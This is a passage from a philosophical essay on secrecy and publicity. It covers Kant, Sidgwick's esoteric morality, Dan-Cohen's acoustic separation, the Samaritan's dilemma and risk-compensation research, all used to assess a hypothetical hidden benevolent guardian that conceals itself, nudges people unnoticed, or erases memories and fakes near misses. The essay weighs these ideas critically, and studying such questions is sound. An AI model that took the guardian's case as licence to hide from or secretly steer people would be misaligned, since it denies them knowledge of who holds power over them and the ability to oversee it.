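Kant says that we can foresee the opposition a priori, but nobody can predict by reasoning alone what real people will do. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that his idea of necessary opposition hardly makes sense unless he means an ideal public. The encyclopedia's notes quote Davis, a critic of Kant's principle, who describes this public as rational agents who demand only that people act with respect for the right of humanity.

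This reading makes the third step of Kant's argument secure, but only because it describes people as demanding nothing except respect for rights, so they oppose a maxim only when it violates rights. To find out whether they would oppose a maxim, we first have to work out whether it violates anyone's rights, and then we no longer need to consult them. Walzer has a similar worry, mentioned in the notes, that once we have made an imaginary conversation ideal enough, it is unclear why anyone needs to converse.

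*The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* argues against separating the ideal public so sharply from the real one, because people in actual debates already appeal to standards that would make them an ideal public if they followed them consistently. If this is right, we can learn something from real objections after discounting those that come from greed or fear, which is close to what Luban's condition requires.

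The test also applies differently to the guardian if the public is ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Kant's ideal public seems only to judge maxims, while people in Sidgwick's examples also act on what they learn. A public that only judges can't become passive and neglect its smoke alarms, so the result depends instead on whether the guardian's maxim respects people's rights. If people have a right to know who holds power over them, an ideal public would oppose the hidden guardian, even though telling real people about it would only harm them. If they have no such right, an ideal public might not oppose it.

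Davis complains that Kant's principle permits extreme secrecy. Lipping (2020), in *Kant and the Two Principles of Publicity*, thinks the complaint is misplaced and blames it partly on a confused rendering of the affirmative principle. Still, the ideal-public reading invites the complaint, because under that reading an official who is confident that perfectly rational people would approve of his maxim need not tell any real people about it.

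### The case for the broad reading

Defenders of the broad reading can appeal to the argument Kant gives just before the formula. He argues that if we set aside everything particular about public law, what remains is its form, which is publicity. Every legal claim must be capable of publicity, because we can conceive of justice only as publicly known, and rights come only from justice. A claim that has to stay secret therefore cannot be a right, and whoever acts on it acts without right, even if no one affected would object on learning of it.

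Several scholars give publicity a role in Kant's thought that fits this reading. Zöller (2024) treats it as the principle of any politics that conforms with right. Lipping sees it as connecting Kant's scattered writings on subjects from revolution to republican government. Zinkin (2016), in *Making the Ideal Real*, finds a moral duty in Kant not to keep our maxims secret, and argues that openness is how we should deal with evil in a world that falls short of the ideal. If publicity matters this much to Kant, it would be strange for him to value it only as a way to detect what people would resent.

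Kant's dishonest politician provides further examples. Beade (2021), in *La publicidad como criterio de justicia*, discusses three maxims that Kant attributes to him: act first and justify it later, deny what you have done, and divide your opponents in order to rule them. She argues that none of them could survive publicity. The second could fail even if nobody objected. If a ruler announced that he denied all his crimes as a matter of policy, nobody would believe his denials, not even his warmest supporters. So a plainly wrongful maxim can fail just because people know about it. As with the broken promise, though, the wrong might lie in the crimes and the lies about them, and a guardian that only conceals itself has committed no crimes and told no lies.

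The broad reading can explain why a guardian might wrong people without harming or lying to them, because the guardian exercises power over people who do not know it exists. *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* treats Kant's suspicion of secrecy as more convincing when it is a claim about the terms on which people could found a state together. Nobody can agree to terms that must be kept from them, so the guardian's authority could not be among the founding terms, even if people were glad of its help.

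Kant would not have accepted benevolence as an excuse. He distinguishes a conditional duty to be kind from an absolute duty to respect rights, and says that anyone who wants to enjoy feeling benevolent should first make sure they have fulfilled the absolute duty. He also accuses politicians of reducing all duties to benevolence because they would rather be generous to people than be bound by those people's rights. A guardian that answered every question about its authority by pointing to the lives it had saved would also be reducing its duties to benevolence.

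But Kant's claim that justice must be capable of publicity does not fully support the broad reading. A policy may be unfit for publicity because nobody could justify it in public, or because it would stop working once people knew about it. The connection between justice and public knowledge is a good reason to condemn policies of the first kind. It is less clear why it should also condemn a policy that everyone would recognize as just, but that would fail because knowing about it made them relax. The guardian in the passivity case could defend its maxim to anyone, and people might fully accept the defence and still neglect their flood walls.

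A defender can reply that public law has to guide people who know about it, so a rule that works only while they are ignorant of it cannot be law. This is a good reply when someone is making rules for others to follow. It seems not to apply when a guardian catches people who fall, because the guardian isn't then asking them to follow any rule. It is more convincing when the guardian uses hidden nudges to decide which inventions people may have, because it is then limiting their lives as a legislator does, and they cannot find out what the limits are.

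## Sidgwick's secret exceptions and rules meant only for officials

Kant expected people who learned of an unjust policy to resist it, whereas Henry Sidgwick worried about policies that people might approve of and copy. As a utilitarian, Sidgwick thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he asks when a utilitarian may break a generally useful rule, such as the rule against lying.

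Some exceptions need no secrecy. One is lying when asked how you voted in a secret ballot. If everyone knew that voters lie about this, nobody would believe their answers, and the ballot would be even more secret. Sidgwick counts this exception as part of a more detailed rule about truthfulness, which a utilitarian can want everyone to follow.

Other exceptions do good only because they are rare. Sidgwick says that an army marching over a bridge may break it, but that this is no reason for a single traveller to stay off. Similarly, one lie may do more good than harm even though everyone would be worse off if lying became common. Kant would object that the liar cannot want everyone to act on his maxim. Sidgwick replies that the maxim can include the liar's belief that few other people will do the same.

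### Celibacy and lying

Sidgwick compares lying with celibacy. If everyone refused to have children, humanity would die out, and for a utilitarian that would be about the worst thing people could do. Yet we can openly allow anyone to stay celibate, because most people will go on wanting to marry, whatever moralists permit. But people hold back from lying partly because they feel it is wrong for anyone in their position. If everyone agreed that people may lie when they like, Sidgwick says, this feeling "must be expected to decay and vanish".

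Secrecy is needed here because knowing the principle would change how people behave. A policy of telling occasional useful lies would fail if everyone knew the principle behind it, even if nobody disapproved. Disapproval would help, because people shocked by the principle would go on telling the truth. Sidgwick's argument is that the principle would have to be hidden even from people who aren't being lied to, not just that each lie must be hidden from the person who hears it.

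His prediction is plausible for a vague permission such as "lie whenever it does more good than harm", because almost any liar can persuade himself that his lie qualifies. It is less plausible for narrow exceptions. People openly approve of lying to protect a surprise party or to send a murderer the wrong way, and this doesn't seem to have made them much less honest about other things. Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that approving of a useful breach of a rule would do no harm.

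The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways publishing complicated moral rules might backfire. People might spend too long working out what to do, read the exceptions too broadly, or lose confidence in a doctrine with so many exceptions. Delay and misreading are effects of knowing the rules, but loss of confidence is closer to an objection, since people would be turning against the doctrine.

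Sidgwick thought that these problems would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians. Each would expect the others to reason as he did, so nobody could justify a lie by arguing that few others would lie. The encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Adrian Piper doubts this. If everyone knew that others would keep a promise only when a fresh calculation favoured it, they would find it hard to predict one another and plan together. Even enlightened utilitarians might then have a reason for secrecy. If Piper is right, knowledge can do damage even when nobody is stupid or wicked, just as sensible people might neglect their smoke alarms once they knew about a guardian.

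### Secrecy about secrecy

Sidgwick concludes that utilitarians may sometimes have to practise an "esoteric morality", in which only a few people know certain true moral principles. It may be right to recommend something privately but not openly, or to teach it to one group and not to another. Some acts may be right only if they stay fairly secret. In the extreme case, it may be right to do something in perfect secrecy that one should not recommend even to a friend.

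Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend him in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), which also appeared in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013). Consequentialism is the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs, and it judges acts by how good their results are. They give an example for each degree of secrecy:

- Well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can spare, but a public appeal for 10% of income would raise more, because a stricter demand would make many people cynical about morality. A consequentialist should advocate 10% in public and ask for more only from a friend who could live up to it.
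- An officer teaches a few carefully chosen people how to break terrorists psychologically, and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely.
- A general quietly spares a deserter who has two small children. The army would fight less well if fathers of young children knew that they could desert without punishment.
- A surgeon secretly kills a patient during an operation that he could have completed successfully, because the patient's organs will save four other people.

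These examples involve different kinds of secrecy. The fathers in the army might be delighted by the general's mercy, and their delight is the reason to hide it from them, so his secrecy is effect-dependent. Patients who heard about the surgeon would stay away from hospitals because they would object, with good reason, to being killed. De Lazari-Radek and Singer add that doctors might become more arrogant if they heard that such killings could be justified, so the surgeon has both reasons for secrecy. They accept that he acts rightly if the secrecy is perfect, although they think that in the real world we should tell doctors never to consider it. Many readers will take this example as a reason to reject esoteric morality, but they may be reacting to the killing, and that reaction shouldn't count against the general.

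Most people reject the idea that secrecy can make a bad act right, and Sidgwick thinks it is useful that they do. Social disapproval can discourage wrongdoing only when the wrongdoing comes to light, and people are already inclined to hide what they do wrong. Concealment also harms a person's honesty. Sidgwick therefore concludes that the belief that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret, and that if this proves difficult, it may be best for ordinary morality to repudiate it. He published this argument in a book that had reached its seventh edition by 1907. David Luban calls the position "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

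De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that defending esoteric morality in public is paradoxical, and they tell readers that reluctance to agree is a good thing. Because they defend it openly, readers may now wonder whether they believe what they advocate elsewhere. In Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suggests that Singer settled on a public target of 10% because the true demands of utilitarianism put people off. Singer had written something similar in a 2002 book, in a passage that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints, where he said that we ought to advocate a milder morality if advocating a very demanding one has worse consequences. Caplan's suspicion counts against esoteric morality only because its defenders argued for it publicly, so Sidgwick could have cited it as a reason to keep the doctrine secret.

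A guardian has less need for this second layer of secrecy. People could discuss whether a hidden guardian would be justified, and even agree that it would be, without finding out whether they had one. The possibility of having one might make some people slightly careless, but much less so than knowing they had one.

Esoteric morality differs from a self-effacing theory, which would have the best results if nobody believed it. A painter may create more happiness by caring about her painting for its own sake than by painting to create happiness. If all of life were like that, even enlightened utilitarians would do best to forget utilitarianism, and nobody would be left to keep the secret. Bernard Williams argued that a utilitarianism that didn't influence how anyone thought would hardly deserve the name. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree with Derek Parfit, who replied that a theory can be the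 best one even if people ought not to believe it. They also doubt that utilitarianism would have to disappear completely, since reformers such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill did a lot of good by believing it. In any case, a guardian cannot forget its own policy, because it has to know that it is a guardian in order to rescue anyone.

### The two sealed rooms

According to Sidgwick, ordinary morality already relies on a split of this kind in its attitude to rebellion. Most people think rebellion is sometimes right, but also that governments should always resist it and punish the leaders severely if it fails, since otherwise people would rebel without good reason. Governments can sustain such punishment only if the public condemns rebels as wicked and not merely unlucky. So it may be best for a rebel to act and for everyone else to blame him.

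Sidgwick's example concerns a law that punishes someone who may have done right, whereas the law professor Meir Dan-Cohen considers how the law can excuse someone who has done wrong. *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) begins with Bentham's observation that a ban on stealing and an order to judges to hang convicted thieves are two different laws, addressed to different people. Bentham thought that the order to judges implied the ban, but Dan-Cohen argues that the two need not match. He calls a rule for the public a conduct rule and a rule for officials a decision rule. He asks us to imagine the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, where each group hears only the rules meant for it, and calls this arrangement "acoustic separation".

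His main example is duress, the defence that someone committed a crime because of a threat. Suppose robbers threaten to break a man's legs unless he drives them to a bank. Some lawyers would refuse him the defence because they think the law should be firmest when the temptation to commit a crime is strongest. Others think it unfair to punish him for giving in to pressure that the judge might have given in to as well. The law seems to have to give up some deterrence or some compassion.

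With acoustic separation, the public would hear only that helping robbers is a crime, and judges would hear that they should not punish people who gave in to serious threats. In the real world, a man who has heard of the defence may give in sooner. This would happen even if everyone thought the defence was fair, so the reason for keeping it from the public is effect-dependent.

Dan-Cohen calls this effect likely, but it could be small. Someone threatened with broken legs is probably not thinking about criminal law, and if he would give in anyway, keeping the defence secret from him achieves nothing. Secrecy can deter only people who would refuse for fear of prison but would give in if they expected to be excused.

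Secrecy of this kind can harm people who obey the law because they don't know a court would excuse them for breaking it. Dan-Cohen remarks that defendants are unlikely to complain when they expected punishment and don't get it. Kerr (2026), in *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress*, similarly says that reliance and fair warning, which matter elsewhere in criminal law, are out of place for excuses such as duress. But suppose the driver refuses because he is afraid of prison, and the robbers break his legs. He would have driven the car if he had known that the court would excuse him, and he might fairly ask why he should suffer so that everyone else is deterred. There may be too few people like him to defeat the policy, but his complaint is still serious.

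Dan-Cohen thinks real legal systems have partial acoustic separation, because some messages reach officials more reliably than the public. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges might use this. They could announce in plain words that ignorance of the law is no excuse, and then excuse an ignorant defendant in technical language about the mental element of the offence. Each statement might be defensible on its own, but a layman who understood only the plain one would form a false belief. If judges intended this, it would be close to deception. Another of Dan-Cohen's examples is not telling jurors that they have the power to nullify unjust laws.

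He does not claim that anyone planned all this. A defence may be obscure just because few people read law reports, whereas the guardian's existence stays unknown only because the guardian hides it.

Dan-Cohen notes that even with the imaginary rooms, people could work out the decision rules from the pattern of judgments, and officials would take their knowledge with them when they left office. He wonders whether each door would need a device that made officials forget. Tegmark's protector god deals with the same two problems by letting some disasters happen and erasing memories.

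Dan-Cohen says that he does not mean his examples as an endorsement. He concludes that giving different messages to officials and to the public is compatible with the rule of law, but that this compatibility is not enough to make the practice legitimate.

### Objections to Government House

Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer illustrate the objection with white administrators sitting in cane chairs and discussing how best to rule the natives. The administrators can consult one another and the imperial government at home, but not the people their decisions affect. It helps to ask which of the picture's unattractive features depend on secrecy.

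Much of the objection is to rule by an elite that consults nobody else. Colonial subjects generally knew who ruled them, and it would have been little better if the governor had openly announced that he would never ask for their views. This part of the objection holds even if people really would misuse some principle once they learned it. They might still think of a better remedy than being kept ignorant, but an elite that cannot discuss the principle with them will never hear it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that such an elite will also tend to convince itself that whatever suits it is best for everyone.

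The picture is also insulting. Sidgwick writes of "the vulgar", in whose hands utilitarian calculations would lead to bad results. If ordinary people could handle the calculations, he has insulted them and has no good reason for secrecy either. If they couldn't, his low opinion is accurate, and thinking that someone is bad at a difficult calculation need not be contempt. So this part of the objection depends largely on whether they really would calculate badly. But the elite has a motive to believe they would, and as long as the secret holds, nobody gets a chance to prove the elite wrong.

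De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that these dangers, among others, give consequentialists good reason to be open most of the time. People need a shared code to trust one another, and adults can't easily teach children a secret morality. Many people also want others to be honest with them, even about things they would never find out, and a utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences has to count that. But these reasons all concern the results of secrecy, so on this view a large enough benefit could outweigh them. They also argue that whether a secret act can be right is a moral question, which can't be settled by defining morality as a public code, and they accuse John Rawls and Bernard Gert of doing this.

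Brad Hooker rejects Sidgwick's position more firmly. As a rule-consequentialist, he holds that the right act is the one that follows the moral code whose general acceptance would have the best results. In his book *Ideal Code, Real World*, he imagines a million people who can understand only very simple rules and one genius who could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker says the genius should follow the simple rules like everybody else, unless that would lead to disaster.

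De Lazari-Radek and Singer use the exception about disaster to argue against Hooker. They imagine that the million are soldiers defending their country from an unjust invasion. Left to their own judgement, the soldiers would run away at the first sign of danger, so their commanders teach them to stay at their posts until ordered to retreat. The genius serves with them. When he correctly sees that resistance is hopeless, he escapes, and a television crew asks him why he didn't stay. If he gives his real reason, other soldiers will start judging for themselves and the country may fall. By Hooker's own standard, it seems, the genius should make up a different reason.

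The example is far-fetched, but it shows that Hooker can't rule out esoteric morality from the start. The size of the effect also matters. The genius's lie is tempting only because we are told that honesty would lose the war. If honesty would just make a few soldiers less steady, Hooker could consistently tell him to be honest.

Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), discusses the requirement that moral rules be suitable for people to teach, acknowledge openly and use in justifying themselves to others. He points out how far act-consequentialism, which judges every act directly by its results, can depart from this. Blaming and punishing are acts too, so on that view it may be right to punish someone for doing what was right, as Sidgwick accepted in the case of rebels. Hooker returned to the gap between rightness and blame in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016).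 De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that rules should guide our decisions and make up our public morality. Hooker argues that if nobody should be blamed for following the best such rules, there is strong reason to think that the same rules determine what is permissible. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) responds to him and discusses wide and narrow definitions of "ethics", so part of the disagreement may be about what the word covers.

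Hooker's publicity requirement is aimed at secret moral principles as such, so it would apply even to a genius who had no power over anyone and thought highly of his neighbours. It also applies when the claimed effect is real, except where openness would be disastrous. It therefore challenges effect-dependent secrecy more directly than Williams's objection does, although it will mainly persuade people who already think of morality as a shared code.

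These objections apply less strongly to judges who keep quiet about duress. The judges are an elite, but in many countries a legislature can overrule them, and it isn't contemptuous to think that people respond to the threat of prison. The judges might still violate Hooker's requirement if they told the public that a threat is never an excuse, because they would be following a different rule that they could not openly admit to.

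### Hiding an agent

Sidgwick's utilitarians hide a moral principle, and Dan-Cohen's judges hide a legal defence. Both leave people with a mistaken idea of what they may do or what will happen to them if they do it. The guardian hides a fact about the world, that it exists and sometimes intervenes. The people it protects can still have accurate moral beliefs. They and the guardian agree that they should maintain their flood walls and help strangers in danger.

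So the guardian can largely meet Hooker's requirement. Parents could teach their children its maxim, to avert grave harms that people cannot avert for themselves. Publishing a principle about useful lies would produce more liars, but people who learned about the guardian would lack the power to imitate it and would be more likely to rely on it.

Sidgwick feared that ordinary people would misunderstand his principle or apply it badly. The guardian in the passivity case doesn't need a low opinion of anyone. People would understand their situation very well, and many would be sensible to relax. The guardian could expect this even of engineers and philosophers.

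In other respects the guardian's secrecy is harder to defend. Someone who thinks carefully about lying may arrive at Sidgwick's exceptions on her own, and anyone patient enough can look up the law of duress. But people need evidence to discover a guardian, and the guardian controls most of it. The guardian's subjects are also worse placed than a colonial governor's subjects, who could at least petition him.

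## Passivity and risk compensation

In the passivity case, the guardian hides because it predicts that people who knew of it would stop testing their smoke alarms and repairing their flood walls. We have assumed so far that this prediction is right. Economists and psychologists have studied two kinds of behaviour that would support it. One is passivity, in which people make less effort because they believe someone else will help them, and the other is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they believe they are better protected. A man who neglects his flood wall because he expects a guardian to save him is passive, and if he also builds a second house nearer the river, he is compensating. Both effects occur, but they are often modest and not always clearly bad for the people concerned.

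### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan analysed passivity in a 1975 essay, since reprinted as *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2025). In it, a Samaritan decides whether to help someone, and the recipient decides how hard to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* sets out the version that Buchanan called "active". Each player ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the Samaritan's ranking first.

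| | Recipient works | Recipient does little |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. Helping gives him 4 instead of 2 if she works, and 3 instead of 1 if she doesn't. If she expected no help, she would work, because working would give her 2 instead of 1. But she knows he will help, so she doesn't work and gets 4 instead of 3. The Samaritan ends up with his second-best outcome, and neither of them can do better by changing only their own choice.

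He could threaten to stop helping unless she works. But if she still doesn't work, carrying out the threat lowers his payoff from 3 to 1, and she knows that. He would have to watch her go hungry, as a ProMarket column on the history of economic ideas explains. Buchanan thought that escaping the dilemma took "strategic courage", a willingness to bear that pain now so that she would make an effort later, and that modern people had become too soft for it. *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, which adds altruism to Buchanan's model, finds that the more altruistic Samaritans are, the less likely they are to show this courage. A benevolent guardian would therefore be unusually bad at making such threats.

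Suppose the recipient doesn't know the Samaritan exists. She thinks she is in the bottom row of the table, so she works, and he secretly helps her. This puts them in the top left corner, his best outcome. If he had bound himself never to help, she would also have worked, but his payoff would have been only 2. Concealment therefore gets her to work, as a commitment not to help would, without requiring him to withhold anything. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) claims that withholding aid is the only way to stop the needy from working less, but it doesn't cover aid that they never notice.

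The recipient gets 3, which is more than the 2 she thinks she is getting but less than the 4 she could have had if she had known. The Samaritan could also reach the same outcome without secrecy if he could bind himself to help her only if she works. She would then be choosing between 3 and 1, and she would work knowing that he would help.

Buchanan also described a "passive" version, in which the Samaritan would rather not help someone who is working but gives in if she stops. The recipient can then stop working to get help, but she can't put this kind of pressure on a guardian she has never heard of.

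The dilemma arises only if the Samaritan minds that the recipient does little. ProMarket points out that a Samaritan who got enough satisfaction from helping would face no dilemma, and neither would a guardian that cared only about safety and could guarantee it.

Sescon argues that the dilemma arises when help replaces the recipient's own effort, but not when it makes that effort more worthwhile. He imagines a farmer who works four hours a day and doesn't grow quite enough to feed his family. If someone gives the family more food than it lacks, the farmer may cut his work to two hours. If he has spare land and someone gives him a tractor and some training, he may work eight hours. In data on Philippine households, Sescon finds that gifts and transfers generally go with shorter working hours, but with longer hours among the people who work hardest.

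Whether a visible guardian made people passive would depend partly on how it helped. If it held back every flood, people wouldn't have much reason to maintain a flood wall. But if it gave accurate warnings a week before each flood, a good wall might be worth more, because people would have time to reinforce it. Tegmark's protector god helps partly by hinting at useful inventions, and people have to work to make use of a hint.

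### Believing that others are listening

The Philippine households received help and knew about it, so we can't tell from their behaviour how much of the effect came from knowing. A hidden guardian helps people without their knowing. To test the guardian's prediction, we would want to change what people believe about help and keep everything else the same.

Darley and Latané did nearly this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They wanted to explain a newspaper report, later disputed, that 38 witnesses had watched a woman's murder in New York without calling the police. They put each student alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and when his turn came again he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only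 his microphone was on, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. Some students believed that only they could hear him, and others that one or four other people could too.

| What the student believed | Number of students | Reported it before his voice cut off | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else could hear | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One other person could hear | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
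| Four other people could hear | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure. Of those who believed they were in the largest group, only 62% did so before the experiment ended, six minutes after the seizure began. There were no other listeners, so the difference came entirely from what the students believed. It did not depend on their disapproving of anything.

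Each listener was less likely to help when there were more of them, but the victim's overall chance of getting help hardly changed. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one of *n* people helps as 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is each person's chance of helping. With the percentages from the table, the victim's chance of getting help before his voice cut off is about 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra listeners mainly delayed help. By 45 seconds, a single listener would have helped him about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have helped yet.

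Later work also makes the effect look less alarming. A 2011 meta-analysis of decades of experiments, by Peter Fischer and colleagues, confirmed that people help less when others are present but found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. In 2019, Richard Philpot and colleagues published a study of security-camera footage of public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine conflicts out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were there. People may find a street fight easier to interpret than a voice on an intercom, and they can see whether anyone else is helping.

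The people in the passivity case are relaxed because they trust the guardian, but Darley and Latané's students were not relaxed. The students who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and sweating palms, and when the experimenter came in they asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn over whether to help. Some may have felt less responsible because others shared the blame. A reliable guardian might make people more passive than another student would, because they would know it was going to act. But when one recorded speaker claimed to be a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward, the students responded no more slowly than with an ordinary companion. Only five students heard that version, so this is weak evidence.

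Someone who uses an AI assistant might do less for himself because of the help he gets or because he knows he can call on it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) examine the effect of the help itself in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They argue that an AI which faithfully carries out people's intentions can still reduce their power to control their future, because it also shapes what they intend. In their simulations, which are simple and have no human participants, truthful and non-coercive systems narrow people's choices by making recommendations, and even a small influence on people's values can greatly change their goals. If the argument is right, a guardian that steered people with unnoticed nudges could erode their independence without their knowing, so keeping itself hidden would prevent only the passivity that comes from belief.

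### Safer cars and faster drivers

The classic evidence on risk compensation concerns cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features had not reduced road deaths. He explained that drivers trade safety for other things, and if a car protects them better, they can drive it harder. *Give PrEP a chance*, a 2019 paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, says that later work has shown his results to be wrong, although the idea has persisted.

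Hedlund reviewed the debate in a lecture in 2000 and described the hypothesis as one in which people "use up" extra safety by acting more riskily. According to Masliah (2018), in *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, Hedlund identified four conditions, any of which makes compensation unlikely:

- People do not easily notice the safety measure.
- It does not affect them physically or mentally.
- They have no motive to change their behaviour.
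- Someone tightly controls what they do.

A hidden guardian relies on the first. The other three could work for a guardian everyone knew about. Such a guardian might, for instance, give people no reason to take more risks, or enforce rules as Tegmark's benevolent dictator does.

The size of the effect matters as much as whether it exists. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, compares the improvement in safety that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour with the improvement that actually follows:

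actual improvement = (1 + *f*) × expected improvement

If *f* is 0, people behave as before and get the full benefit. If *f* is between −1 and 0, they are safer than before, but by less than the engineers hoped. At −1 they use up all the extra safety, and below −1 the measure leaves them less safe than before.

Evans finds examples across almost the whole range. He puts *f* very close to 0 for the protective beams inside car doors, because most drivers don't know they are there. For laws requiring seat belts he puts it between −0.1 and 0.2, so drivers gave up very little of the benefit and may even have become slightly more careful. But when researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers cars with or without anti-lock brakes, those with anti-lock brakes had about as many crashes as the others, though the crashes they seem to have brought on themselves were less severe than those the brakes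 prevented. In another experiment, drivers waiting to cross in front of an oncoming car used up about three-quarters of the safety margin that a more powerful engine gave them.

Over five years, cars hit 177 people at 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 31 people at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but after adjusting for this, the rate was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers any more careful.

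Newer studies also find compensation in some settings and not in others. De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, in *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, describe an experiment in which people laid shingles on a real sloping roof while virtual reality made it seem 20 feet off the ground. With guardrails and a fall-arrest system, they stepped closer to the edge and leaned over it more, and their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%. That figure measures behaviour, not falls, and the participants presumably knew the height wasn't real. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood nearer to someone wearing a mask during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that the compensation was at best partial. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites some studies that found bicycle helmets made no difference to cyclists'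 speed, and another that found men rode faster in a helmet but women did not.

Masliah concludes that compensation generally reduces the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it. He is more sceptical of risk homeostasis, the stronger theory that people adjust their behaviour to maintain a fixed level of risk. He cites the researcher Elvik's complaint that this theory can explain any result. If accidents fall, its defenders can claim that people decided to accept less risk.

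One experiment casts some doubt on how much noticing matters. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, even though the task could not hurt them and nobody had presented the helmet as protection. This is a single study, and psychologists have often failed to replicate unconscious effects of this kind. The result also may not apply to a well-hidden guardian, because the participants could feel the helmet.

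If Masliah is right, people who knew about a guardian would probably still be safer than people who had none, but less safe than if the guardian had protected them in secret. However, a guardian would protect people from nearly everything, which no safety measure does, so the response to it might be much larger than anything in these studies.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of hiding a policy. Suppose someone chooses how much risk to take, *x*. She gains 10*x* − *x*², so extra risk benefits her at first, but each unit adds less than the one before. She expects harm of 6*x*. Her gain minus the expected harm is 4*x* − *x*², which is greatest when *x* is 2.

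A guardian then cuts the harm to 2*x*. If the guardian hides, she still believes the harm is 6*x* and chooses 2. If she knows about the guardian, she maximizes 8*x* − *x*² and chooses 4.

| | Risk she chooses | Gain | Harm | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Hidden guardian | 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Known guardian | 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

The known guardian reduces harm by 4 instead of the 8 an engineer would have predicted, so Evans's *f* is −0.5. Concealment halves the harm from 8 to 4, but by her own valuation it leaves her 4 worse off, because she misses risks that would have been worth taking. A guardian would therefore hide if it considered only the harm, but not if it wanted her to have what she valued.

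Suppose that each unit of risk she takes also does *e* units of harm to other people, even after the guardian's help. The total benefit is then 12 − 2*e* if the guardian hides and 16 − 4*e* if it doesn't. Concealment is better overall only when *e* is greater than 2.

Partial belief has an effect too. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that the guardian exists, she expects harm of (6 − 4*p*)*x* and chooses a risk of 2 + 2*p*. If she thinks the guardian is as likely as not to exist, she chooses 3, halfway between the 2 she would choose if she were sure it didn't exist and the 4 she would choose if she were sure it did. Many people under Tegmark's protector god would be in roughly this position.

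### Learning from disasters that never happen

So far, the example assumes that the woman keeps believing the harm is 6*x*, however little harm she sees. But people also learn about danger from what happens to them and to others. If people stopped drowning in a river, parents would eventually let their children swim in it, even if they had never heard of a guardian. ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes risk homeostasis as treating the rate of traffic accidents as the output of a closed loop, in which people's behaviour produces accidents and people then respond to those accidents. Even without accepting the whole theory, one can think that a long run of good luck makes people bolder.

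If the woman learned only from results, she would gradually work out that the harm was 2*x* and end up choosing 4. The guardian would have gained nothing by hiding. To keep her at 2, it would have to let her go on experiencing harm of 6*x*, the same as she would without a guardian. So if people judge danger entirely by experience, a guardian can prevent carelessness only by giving no help.

In practice people learn more slowly and from other sources. A driver feels her brakes every time she stops and soon learns what they can do. Door beams protect her only in a serious crash, and few drivers have enough of those to learn from them. Evans thought that national statistics on deaths would hardly change how people drove, at least in the short term. A hidden guardian would therefore do best with rare disasters. If it prevents one accidental nuclear war in a century, people see a century without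 nuclear war, which they might well have seen anyway. It would do worse with house fires and drownings, which are common enough that people would notice if they stopped.

Tegmark's protector god lets some harm through to avoid suspicion. A guardian might have to let through even more to keep people careful. It could fake near misses instead, but that would be deception.

Learning from experience also leaves people with the wrong explanation. Parents who think the river has become gentle will be unprepared if the guardian leaves, and so will parents who know the guardian saves their children and have stopped teaching them to swim. But the parents who know about the guardian can ask how long it plans to stay.

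### When people are right to relax

The woman who chooses a risk of 4 has made no mistake, because she knows the true level of harm and has chosen what is best for herself. A guardian that hides so that she will choose 2 overrides her preferences, even though it never forbids her anything. It is as if her doctor exaggerated the dangers of skiing because he would rather she stayed at home.

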